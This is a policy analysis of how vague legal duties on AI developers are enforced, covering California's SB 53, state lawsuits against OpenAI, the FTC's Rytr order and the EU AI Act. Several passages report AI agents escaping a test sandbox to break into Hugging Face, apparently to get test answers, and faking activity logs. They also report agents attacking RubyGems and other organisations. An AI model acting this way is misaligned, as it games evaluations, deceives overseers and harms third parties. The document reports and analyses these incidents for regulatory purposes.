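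The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read this requirement literally. On that reading, GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards because OpenAI had rated its cyber risk high, and OpenAI appeared to have released it without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model.

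For most models the two readings give the same answer. They differ only when a model is good at hacking but can't work alone for long, and OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex in that group. OpenAI has no definitive way to measure autonomy, so it relied on tests that it treats as proxies and on the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

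OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can't stay on task for more than an hour has less opportunity to go rogue. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous. The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. This complaint seems stronger because it holds whichever reading is right.

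The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the Midas Project's claim remains an allegation. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over a different incident.

Firms normally bear the risk that a rule someone else wrote will be interpreted against them. Under SB 53, the firm writes the commitments itself, so it can lower that risk by wording them loosely. Suppose the state would have a 90% chance of proving a breach of a clear commitment, but a 30% chance with an ambiguous one. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, the ambiguous wording cuts the expected penalty from $900,000 to $300,000. A developer can benefit from this without planning to, by leaving an unclear sentence alone until a release depends on it and then adopting the reading that allows the release.

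SB 53 also bans misleading statements about compliance, but it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This is easier to show when the developer's safety framework supports two readings. Contract law has a partial remedy, since courts often resolve ambiguities against whoever drafted the document, and a judge could treat safety frameworks the same way. However, judges tend to narrowly interpret laws that impose penalties, which would help OpenAI.

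The state could have given clearer notice with a specific rule requiring named safeguards for every model that its developer rates high for cyber risk. That would have left nothing to dispute in February. But a company could avoid the safeguards by rating its model lower. To prevent that, the state would need its own tests for dangerous hacking ability. To include OpenAI's condition about autonomy, it would need a test that OpenAI says it doesn't have.

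### The hack that OpenAI did not have to report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to their test. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

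The reporting duty is one of the few parts of SB 53 that resemble a rule. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) lists the four kinds of incident the statute defines. Three involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

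KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that this exclusion covered OpenAI's test. That is debatable, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive their supervisors, and the evaluation group METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But nobody died, and it is hard to say how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe. Even this fairly precise definition requires officials to use their judgement, and in this case they decided in OpenAI's favour.

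OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar breakouts. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company had opposed the law, and its change of mind fits Baker and Raskolnikov's observation that large firms will accept less favourable rules if they are clear. OpenAI also proposed defining the incidents to monitor narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

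Legislators who write a rule after an accident tend to describe that accident, and that definition describes the Hugging Face hack well. In May, agents hijacked a German website, an incident Reuters later tied to OpenAI. The definition fits that incident less well, unless the agents also put confidential information at risk. It would not cover an attack on OpenAI's own systems, although the company separately asked for stronger protection of those.

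State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its more demanding predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the hack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the bill's wording partly supports him. SB 1047 treated a model's autonomous behaviour as an incident if no user had requested it and it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. That definition is broader than SB 53's, and developers would have found it harder to know what to report.

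Legislators also removed parts of SB 53 that might have helped. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, they met opponents' objections by dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust parts of the law by regulation. Without that power, a gap in a definition stays open until the legislature meets and agrees to close it.

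There has therefore been little visible enforcement of the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had predicted this difficulty. It argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute began when a watchdog compared two public documents, which is close to what ARI expected.

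Developers send California assessments of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But the state legislature exempted these assessments and the incident reports from public records requests. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, but it can include only anonymised and aggregated information, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Such a report is unlikely to show whether officials treated developers alike.

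### California sues under older laws

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices and California courts let plaintiffs use it to enforce other statutes.

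The Unfair Competition Law also bans "unfair" and "fraudulent" practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight, while knowing that its safeguards were insufficient. A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as clean air or safe roads. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger everyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from them.

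No court has ruled on any of this. Some of the facts are hardly disputed, but the conclusions that matter most for liability are contested.

| Subject | What California alleges | What OpenAI or METR has acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days | OpenAI accepts that its agents did it, and METR counted about 700 |
| Warning signs | OpenAI ignored or missed them in the weeks before | OpenAI detected irregular activity in May |
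| Other incidents | OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI has publicly disclosed 27 such incidents |
| Public assurances | OpenAI misled its customers and the public | OpenAI says it takes the problem seriously and has been transparent |

According to Bonta, OpenAI itself gave the attorney general's office the figure of 80. METR's investigation doesn't settle whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Mission Local reports that the investigators looked only at 18 days in June and July, and that they agreed not to examine how well the safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. The state will have to prove those points with evidence that OpenAI mostly holds. Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas with public information and redacted messages.

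California wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If the court counted every misleading message to a customer, the total could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. In Calfee and Craswell's model, the firm at least knows the size of the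 penalty D, but OpenAI has to guess that too.

### Why a prosecutor might avoid SB 53

Bonta could have accused OpenAI under SB 53 of breaking its own safety framework, and he does allege that it failed to follow its internal policies. But that claim would have drawn him into an argument about what OpenAI's wording meant, as in February, and SB 53's reporting duty was of no use once state officials had decided that the hack fell below the threshold. SB 53 also provides a civil penalty for breaking a framework, whereas the older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and give up its profits. Such an order probably matters more than a fine to a company of OpenAI's size.

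The older laws also have decades of decisions on what counts as deceptive, so a company that promises constant monitoring can tell in advance that it needs to monitor constantly. The nuisance claim is much less predictable. In 2017, a California appeals court accepted a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. Four years later, Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, reasoning that public nuisance law did not extend to selling a lawful product. An AI developer in early 2026 could not have known from these cases whether an unsafe experiment was a nuisance.

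A narrower rule might have required developers to test models with dangerous hacking skills in an environment with no connection to the internet. OpenAI would have known exactly what to do, but whether the rule covered its conduct would have depended on the drafting. OpenAI believed its environment was isolated, apart from one internal service that fetched software, and the agents escaped through that service. A rule banning every connection, direct or indirect, would have applied, but one requiring "an isolated environment" might have let OpenAI comply formally. In an August letter issued by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), a group of state attorneys general criticized OpenAI for failing to confirm that the environment was secure. A duty to have someone try to break out of the environment before each test would have been quite specific and might have worked.

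### Is OpenAI being singled out?

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published since July and the safeguards it has strengthened.

He is right that other companies have the problem, but this seldom works as a legal defence. It could also hurt OpenAI, because Bonta's case depends on the hack being foreseeable. If every major lab had identified the danger, OpenAI can hardly claim that the hack was a surprise.

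There are reasons other than favouritism to start with OpenAI. Large numbers of its agents attacked another company, and OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim. But some of the evidence that now makes OpenAI look worse than its competitors, including the figure of 80 incidents, came out because the state investigated it. Nobody outside the other companies knows what the same subpoenas would uncover there.

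A developer watching the case might decide it is safer to say less. OpenAI disclosed a hack that no AI law required it to report, and the state now compares the company's 27 public disclosures with the larger number it gave in private. That comparison is fair if the company was hiding the rest, but it still gives other developers a reason to keep quiet about incidents below SB 53's threshold, which are the kind of evidence the law was supposed to produce. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and others treat better evidence as the main purpose of SB 53 and want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A clear duty to report near misses would hold honest and secretive companies to the same rule.

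### Florida and the choice of targets

Florida had sued OpenAI five months earlier, on 1 June, over ChatGPT's effects on its users. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company knowingly released a dangerous product, marketed it to children and concealed the risks. The state also says ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence and causes behavioural addiction. Florida prosecutors have also opened a criminal investigation after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a fatal shooting at Florida State University.

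Florida's civil suit against OpenAI has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. It seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. No court has tested these allegations or those in California. Responding in October to similar suits by other states, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

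Uthmeier, a Republican, and Bonta, a Democrat, sued the same company under similar laws, so party alone doesn't explain who enforces. Republican attorneys general, including Iowa's Brenna Bird and Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday, were also among those who demanded answers about the Hugging Face hack. Sunday said that innovation "cannot come at the expense of public safety" (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). By November at least eight states were suing over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly caused.

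The two officials chose very different targets, though, with Uthmeier pursuing a consumer product and Bonta a laboratory's experiments. The words "unfair" and "nuisance" were broad enough to cover both. Most state attorneys general are elected, and suing a famous company brings publicity, so developers might predict the next case better by following the news than by reading the statutes. This comparison can't establish whether a successor in either office would also have acted against OpenAI, because the offices and the facts both differ.

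Specific rules would have helped with part of Florida's case. The state wants a court to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). A federal statute has set an age limit of 13 for parental consent since 1998, so companies know the cutoff. It is harder to write specific rules that address the claims about self-harm. A legislature can require chatbots to remind teenagers at fixed intervals that they are talking to a machine, as California did in 2025, but a company could comply while its chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice.

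### The order against Rytr

The FTC's case against Rytr is a cleaner test of whether enforcement depends on who holds office, because the agency looked at the same alleged facts twice. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a tool for producing testimonials and reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of deceptive and unfair practices. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the agency alleged that the tool wrote detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from very little input, that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them, and that the tool's "likely only use" was to help people deceive customers.

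Rytr itself had posted no reviews. The FTC argued in part that Rytr had supplied others with the means to deceive, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*. Rytr settled without admitting liability, and the final order of December 2024 banned it from offering any service that generates reviews or testimonials.

The FTC's two Republican commissioners dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, wrote that the order "threatens to turn honest innovators into lawbreakers" (quoted in Mondaq's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*). Ferguson became chairman the next year. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 Ferguson and another Republican, Mark Meador, voted two to none to set the Rytr order aside. They were the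 only members of the five-seat commission at the time (Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025)).

The FTC set aside its final order against Rytr because, it said, the order burdened innovation and the facts in the 2024 complaint did not amount to a violation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the decision as the FTC's first action under the AI Action Plan. The people applying the statute's ban on unfair and deceptive practices had changed, but the ban itself and Rytr's alleged conduct had not.

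The reversal may still have been correct. A tool that drafts reviews can help an honest customer who writes badly, and Ferguson had made his legal objections when he was in the minority, well before the White House asked for a review. But because Rytr settled, no judge ever decided whether supplying such a tool breaks the law. Neither the 2024 reading nor the 2025 one has been tested in court, and a future commission could return to the first. A competitor that dropped its own review tool in response to the 2024 order lost business because of a reading that lasted only a year, and ended up worse off than if it had ignored the order.

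Rytr had no reason to challenge the reversal, and the law firm Alston & Bird reports that Rytr consented. Consumers misled by fake reviews had no part in the proceedings. The reversal raises the same problem with reviewing leniency, but here the FTC published its decision and reasons, so outsiders could at least see the change and argue about it.

The FTC did have a specific rule against fake consumer reviews, which took effect in October 2024 and bans businesses from writing, selling or buying them. The rule gives clear notice to anyone who posts such reviews. But it might not have covered Rytr, because it is less clear that a company "writes" a fake review when a subscriber produces one with its software. The FTC had relied on its broader powers instead. The rule was still in force when the commissioners set aside the Rytr order. Repealing the rule would have required them to publish a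 proposal and consider public comments, whereas setting aside the order took only two votes.

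## Enforcing broad duties on AI developers in Europe

An American developer can face lawsuits from several state attorneys general and the FTC, each relying on its own broad statute. In the European Union, only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Having only one set of officials to understand should make the law more predictable for developers, but those officials are new to enforcement too. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could not compel or punish anyone until 2 August 2026.

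### Large powers and a small office

The European Commission's guidance and *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, describe much the same powers.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
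| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The €15 million figure matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, several hundred times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If Calfee and Craswell's model is a fair guide, a penalty of that size is more likely to make a firm overcautious than make it give up. Developers can also be fined for refusing to answer a request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

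The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before ordering changes under Article 93. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding, which turns a broad duty into a specific rule for one company, much as the FTC's orders did after *LabMD*.

The Commission prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues", which it calls its "first tool of choice", and it has told providers that in one important way "nothing changes in August". This approach is close to what Black called substantive principles-based regulation, and it is a sensible way for a new office to learn. But because the dialogues are private, other developers can't find out from them what the Office has accepted.

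Days before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had told the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in an AI safety unit, as reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The counts of 36 and over 40 may use different dates or definitions. The think tank Pour Demain found the planned staffing and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

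Virkkunen also said that most of the staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That is encouraging, because examiners' experience seemed to matter more than their numbers in American bank supervision. The Office can also consult 60 outside experts, listed on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, who can alert it to systemic risks and advise on how to evaluate models. One of them is Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*.

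Evaluators also need access to models, and before August the Commission could only request it. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But the EU waited three months for access to the company's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Article 92 now lets the Commission require access, though its staff still need the expertise to evaluate the models.

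### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so the date probably comes from first-hand knowledge. News outlets reported the requests two days later. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline (European Commission, *Article 91*).

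Virkkunen described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they secure their models and physical infrastructure so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor how models are used after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

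A fixed requirement made the copyright requests easy to target. Every provider has to publish a summary of its training data, and the Commission has designed a form for it. Officials could see which companies had not published the form, and wrote to them and to companies that had ignored informal questions. They couldn't see from outside whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, so they had to ask for explanations, which they will now have to judge. (The form doesn't end all argument. The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary, and Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* describes disclosures that were still vague.)

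Some of the safety questions went beyond the text of the Act. The questions about theft follow directly from Article 55, which requires adequate cybersecurity for a model and its physical infrastructure. But the article doesn't require developers to let outsiders test their models or to act on outsiders' advice. Signatories to the Code of Practice, however, are expected to arrange independent evaluations in many cases.

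Mätzler also noticed that the Office assumed providers had already checked whether they met the Act's criteria, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters "another way". Several of these steps are in the Act, but the Act lets a company that hasn't signed the Code prove compliance by any adequate means. Mätzler's account suggests that officials instead measure everyone against the Code's chapters, which a developer that had read only the Act would not have prepared for.

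Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close contact with some of them for months. This is a reasonable way to use a small staff, and it rewards companies for talking early. But two developers with identical safeguards may get different treatment because one has better relations with the Office. Outsiders could not check whether this had happened, since Virkkunen did not say which providers had received letters.

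On 31 July, the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking incidents involving their models, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and, despite the early talks, sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

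It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents at all (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers argue in a report by Constantin's outlet that this puts the labs' tests out of the Commission's reach. Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). The lawyers have the plainer reading of the exemption. But the Act also requires developers to test their models adversarially, and it would be odd if they had no responsibility for how they ran those tests. The Commission can ask questions without settling this, but a fine would probably bring the issue before the Court of Justice.

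### What counts as a "serious incident"?

Article 55 also requires developers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* compares what happened after three incidents involving OpenAI in 2026.

| Incident | Did OpenAI report it to the AI Office? |
|---|---|
| May: agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials | No |
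| June: a breach of an Australian government health portal | OpenAI has not said |
| July: agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes |

LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the law may partly explain the difference. The Act defines a serious incident by its results. It has to lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
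- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as a tool that screens job applicants. When they added the duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, they reused the definition without adapting it.

On a literal reading of the AI Act, OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face hack. The hack injured nobody, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing public points to a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining ground is harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects in this part of the Act.

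The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines on general-purpose models extend "serious incidents" to serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, such as cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", which includes a model copying itself out of a secure environment. The Code of Practice has similar wording. LawAI finds this reading persuasive because the reporting duty exists so that officials learn about dangers that only the developer can see, and EU courts interpret a provision in light of its purpose. But neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

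The broader reading also leaves open whether a breach "related to the model" means only an attack on the model or also an attack by the model on somebody else. LawAI argues that it covers both, since a model that exfiltrates itself is carrying out the attack. Nobody has defined "serious" either. The Hugging Face hack looks serious by most measures, if only because so many agents took part. RubyGems is a harder case, because flooding a public registry with packages could be anything from a nuisance to the start of a major attack.

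The company must then determine which model was responsible, because the Act mainly covers models on the EU market. OpenAI says the internal model that drove most of the Hugging Face hack was "not intended for public release". But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, after the incident began and before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that Sol's part in the hack was enough to require a report on the whole incident, including the internal model. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report the incident to the AI Office.

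Suppose a company's lawyers think the Commission has an 80% chance of winning each of four arguments: that cyberattacks count, that attacks by a model count, that this attack was serious, and that the Act covers the model. If the arguments were independent, the chance that the company had to report would be only 41%. The actual chance is higher, because a judge who looks to the law's purpose on one point would probably do so on the others. Still, a company that would prefer not to report can find respectable legal grounds for keeping quiet.

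The incident that attracted the most attention was a hack that OpenAI reported. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. LawAI says that OpenAI notified the AI Office. Both could be right if the post came first, but then the AI Office would have heard about the hack after the public did, without the warning this duty should provide.

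The vague European definition still worked better than California's more precise one, which state officials decided did not cover the hack. California would have had to amend its statute to broaden its definition, whereas the Commission had broadened its reading a year earlier by publishing guidelines. OpenAI therefore had better notice than the broadcasters in *Fox*. But the Commission could not yet fine anyone when the RubyGems incident happened, which OpenAI could cite as a further defence of its silence. LawAI wants the AI Office to amend the guidelines to settle the main doubts, including whether developers must report near misses.

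### Late standards and moving deadlines

Companies have also been unsure when some of the Act's duties would begin. High-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, have to meet broad requirements, including an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards bodies were supposed to specify what this means, and a company that followed their standards would be presumed to comply. But the standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, so companies had to prepare for duties due to begin in August 2026 without the standards.

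In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to delay these duties. It argued that without standards, guidance and national authorities in place, companies would spend more on compliance and still not know whether they had complied. The authorities were late. The deadline for telling the Commission about single contact points for enforcement was August 2025, but only eight of the 27 member states had done so by March 2026, according to 高's report.

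Under the proposal, Lawfare explains, the start date would have depended on when the standards and the arrangements for checking products were ready. Companies would have had to predict a standards committee's progress. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to TechStory, less than three months before the original deadline. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028 (new dates from Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The amending law did not delay the duties of frontier developers.

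More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the Commission's wider plans to loosen digital laws, which included this delay. The EU's data protection authorities also worried about the delay's effect on fundamental rights, and asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly, so a recruitment tool that goes on sale during the extra sixteen months may never have to comply.

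The Commission has a good argument for delay where a duty depends on a measurement with no agreed method. Its argument is weaker for duties such as keeping logs or assigning someone to oversee a system, since a company can do much of that without a standard. The delay also penalised firms that spent money to meet the original deadline of August 2026, since they gained little over competitors that waited. More firms may wait next time, and even an exact date gives them little certainty if they expect legislators to move it.

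### Italy's case against ChatGPT

The AI Office's inquiries are too recent to show how such disputes end. Italy's dispute with OpenAI under an older law took three years.

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The Garante was applying the General Data Protection Regulation, an EU law from 2016 that doesn't mention language models. The regulation requires any company that uses personal data to be open about it and to have a legal basis for using it, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not outweigh. The Garante doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models on the data it had collected. It also objected that nothing stopped children from signing up.

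In April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training even if they had never used ChatGPT, and ask users to confirm their age. OpenAI made changes and restored the service on 28 April. Within a month, the Garante had turned broad principles into a fairly specific list of requirements for one company.

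The larger question was whether a developer could rely on "legitimate interest" to train a model on people's data. Europe's data protection authorities jointly gave a qualified yes in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. In the same week, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not been transparent enough, and had failed to notify it of a data breach in March 2023. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy over the relevant period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

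Supporters of principles can point out that the Garante acted four months after ChatGPT's launch, when nobody had written a rule for chatbots, and that OpenAI changed its service because of the order, regardless of the fine. But OpenAI received its list of requirements only after it had lost access to the Italian market. No other EU country blocked ChatGPT, although all of them apply the same regulation. The AI Act avoids that kind of disagreement between national regulators by giving the Commission sole power over general-purpose models, but it does not shorten the wait for a court to decide what a duty means.

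### What signing the Code is worth

The Commission's main remedy for uncertainty is the Code of Practice, which "further specifies" the Act's requirements (European Commission, 2026). The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it. Signatories know which documents to write and when to send them. For example, the Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Code gives signatories five days to send their first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

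Signatories also get somewhat gentler supervision. According to LawAI, the Commission has said that it will focus on whether they follow the Code and that they can count on "increased trust". It must also take their commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. These benefits are useful but weaker than a safe harbour, because a court could still decide that the Act requires more than the Code does. Britain's banks had a similar problem when they relied on the FSA's detailed rules.

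Signatories gain part of this certainty by giving up an argument. A company that has not signed can insist that the Act's definition of a serious incident excludes most cyberattacks, whereas a signatory has agreed to report the serious ones. This is the trade of leniency for clarity that Baker and Raskolnikov describe. Yet OpenAI signed the Code and did not report the RubyGems incident. Either the wording allowed it to decide that the incident was not serious, or it broke its commitment.

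The Code gives the least guidance on the most important judgement, how much risk is acceptable, because each signatory proposes and defends its own limits. The signatories' taskforce spent its third meeting on how to assess risks, including forecasting when models will reach dangerous capabilities and identifying scenarios of harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. By then, companies had already committed to making these assessments without knowing the details, though they may welcome the chance to work them out with officials.

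In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that a company outside the Code compare its own methods with the Code's measures and explain the gaps. It also warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. This applies to Meta and, in part, to Elon Musk's xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security and has to prove in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

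Companies that don't sign the Code can use methods its drafters never considered, which is one of the intended benefits of principles. But they still have to study the Code closely to answer the Commission's questions, and they have no seat on the taskforce that discusses how to apply it. A small developer with a better way of testing models might reasonably decide it is cheaper to sign and use the familiar method.

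## What fixed rules do better, and where they fail

The Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach shows the advantages of a fixed rule. A developer's lawyers may dispute whether a breach was serious, but the length of the deadline is clear. The developer can plan for it in advance and knows that other signatories have the same one. An official can prove that a report was late by comparing two dates.

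A fixed deadline also helps an official under pressure. If a company asks for another week, or a minister asks on its behalf, the official can answer that nobody in the office has the power to grant it. An official who must decide whether a report arrived "without undue delay" can't say that. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, thinks people often overstate the certainty that rules bring, and treats rules mainly as devices for allocating power. Under a rule, the decision belongs to whoever wrote it, not to the official handling the case. That might have helped with the American state supervisors who were lenient with local banks in a downturn. But the people who write a rule must decide before seeing the case, and they may know less than the official would.

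Bank capital regulation is a good test of these advantages because regulators have tried both crude measures and elaborate models, and researchers can compare them with what later happened to the banks.

### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders have put into the business or left in it. A bank with €100 of loans and €8 of capital can lose €8 before its depositors and other creditors lose anything. Deposit insurance and bailouts pass some of a bank's losses on to other people, so shareholders usually want less capital than the public would like, and regulators therefore set a minimum.

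The first international minimum for bank capital, the Basel I agreement of 1988, was 30 pages long. Regulators sorted assets into a few groups and gave each group a fixed risk weight between 0 and 100%. A bank multiplied each asset by its weight, added up the results and had to hold capital of at least 8% of the total. Loans to companies had a weight of 100%, so a €100 loan required €8 of capital whether the borrower was thriving or struggling. Struggling borrowers paid more interest, which gave banks a reason to prefer them. According to the Bank of England's *Constraining discretion in bank regulation*, regulators also thought that risk was shifting into the groups with lower weights.

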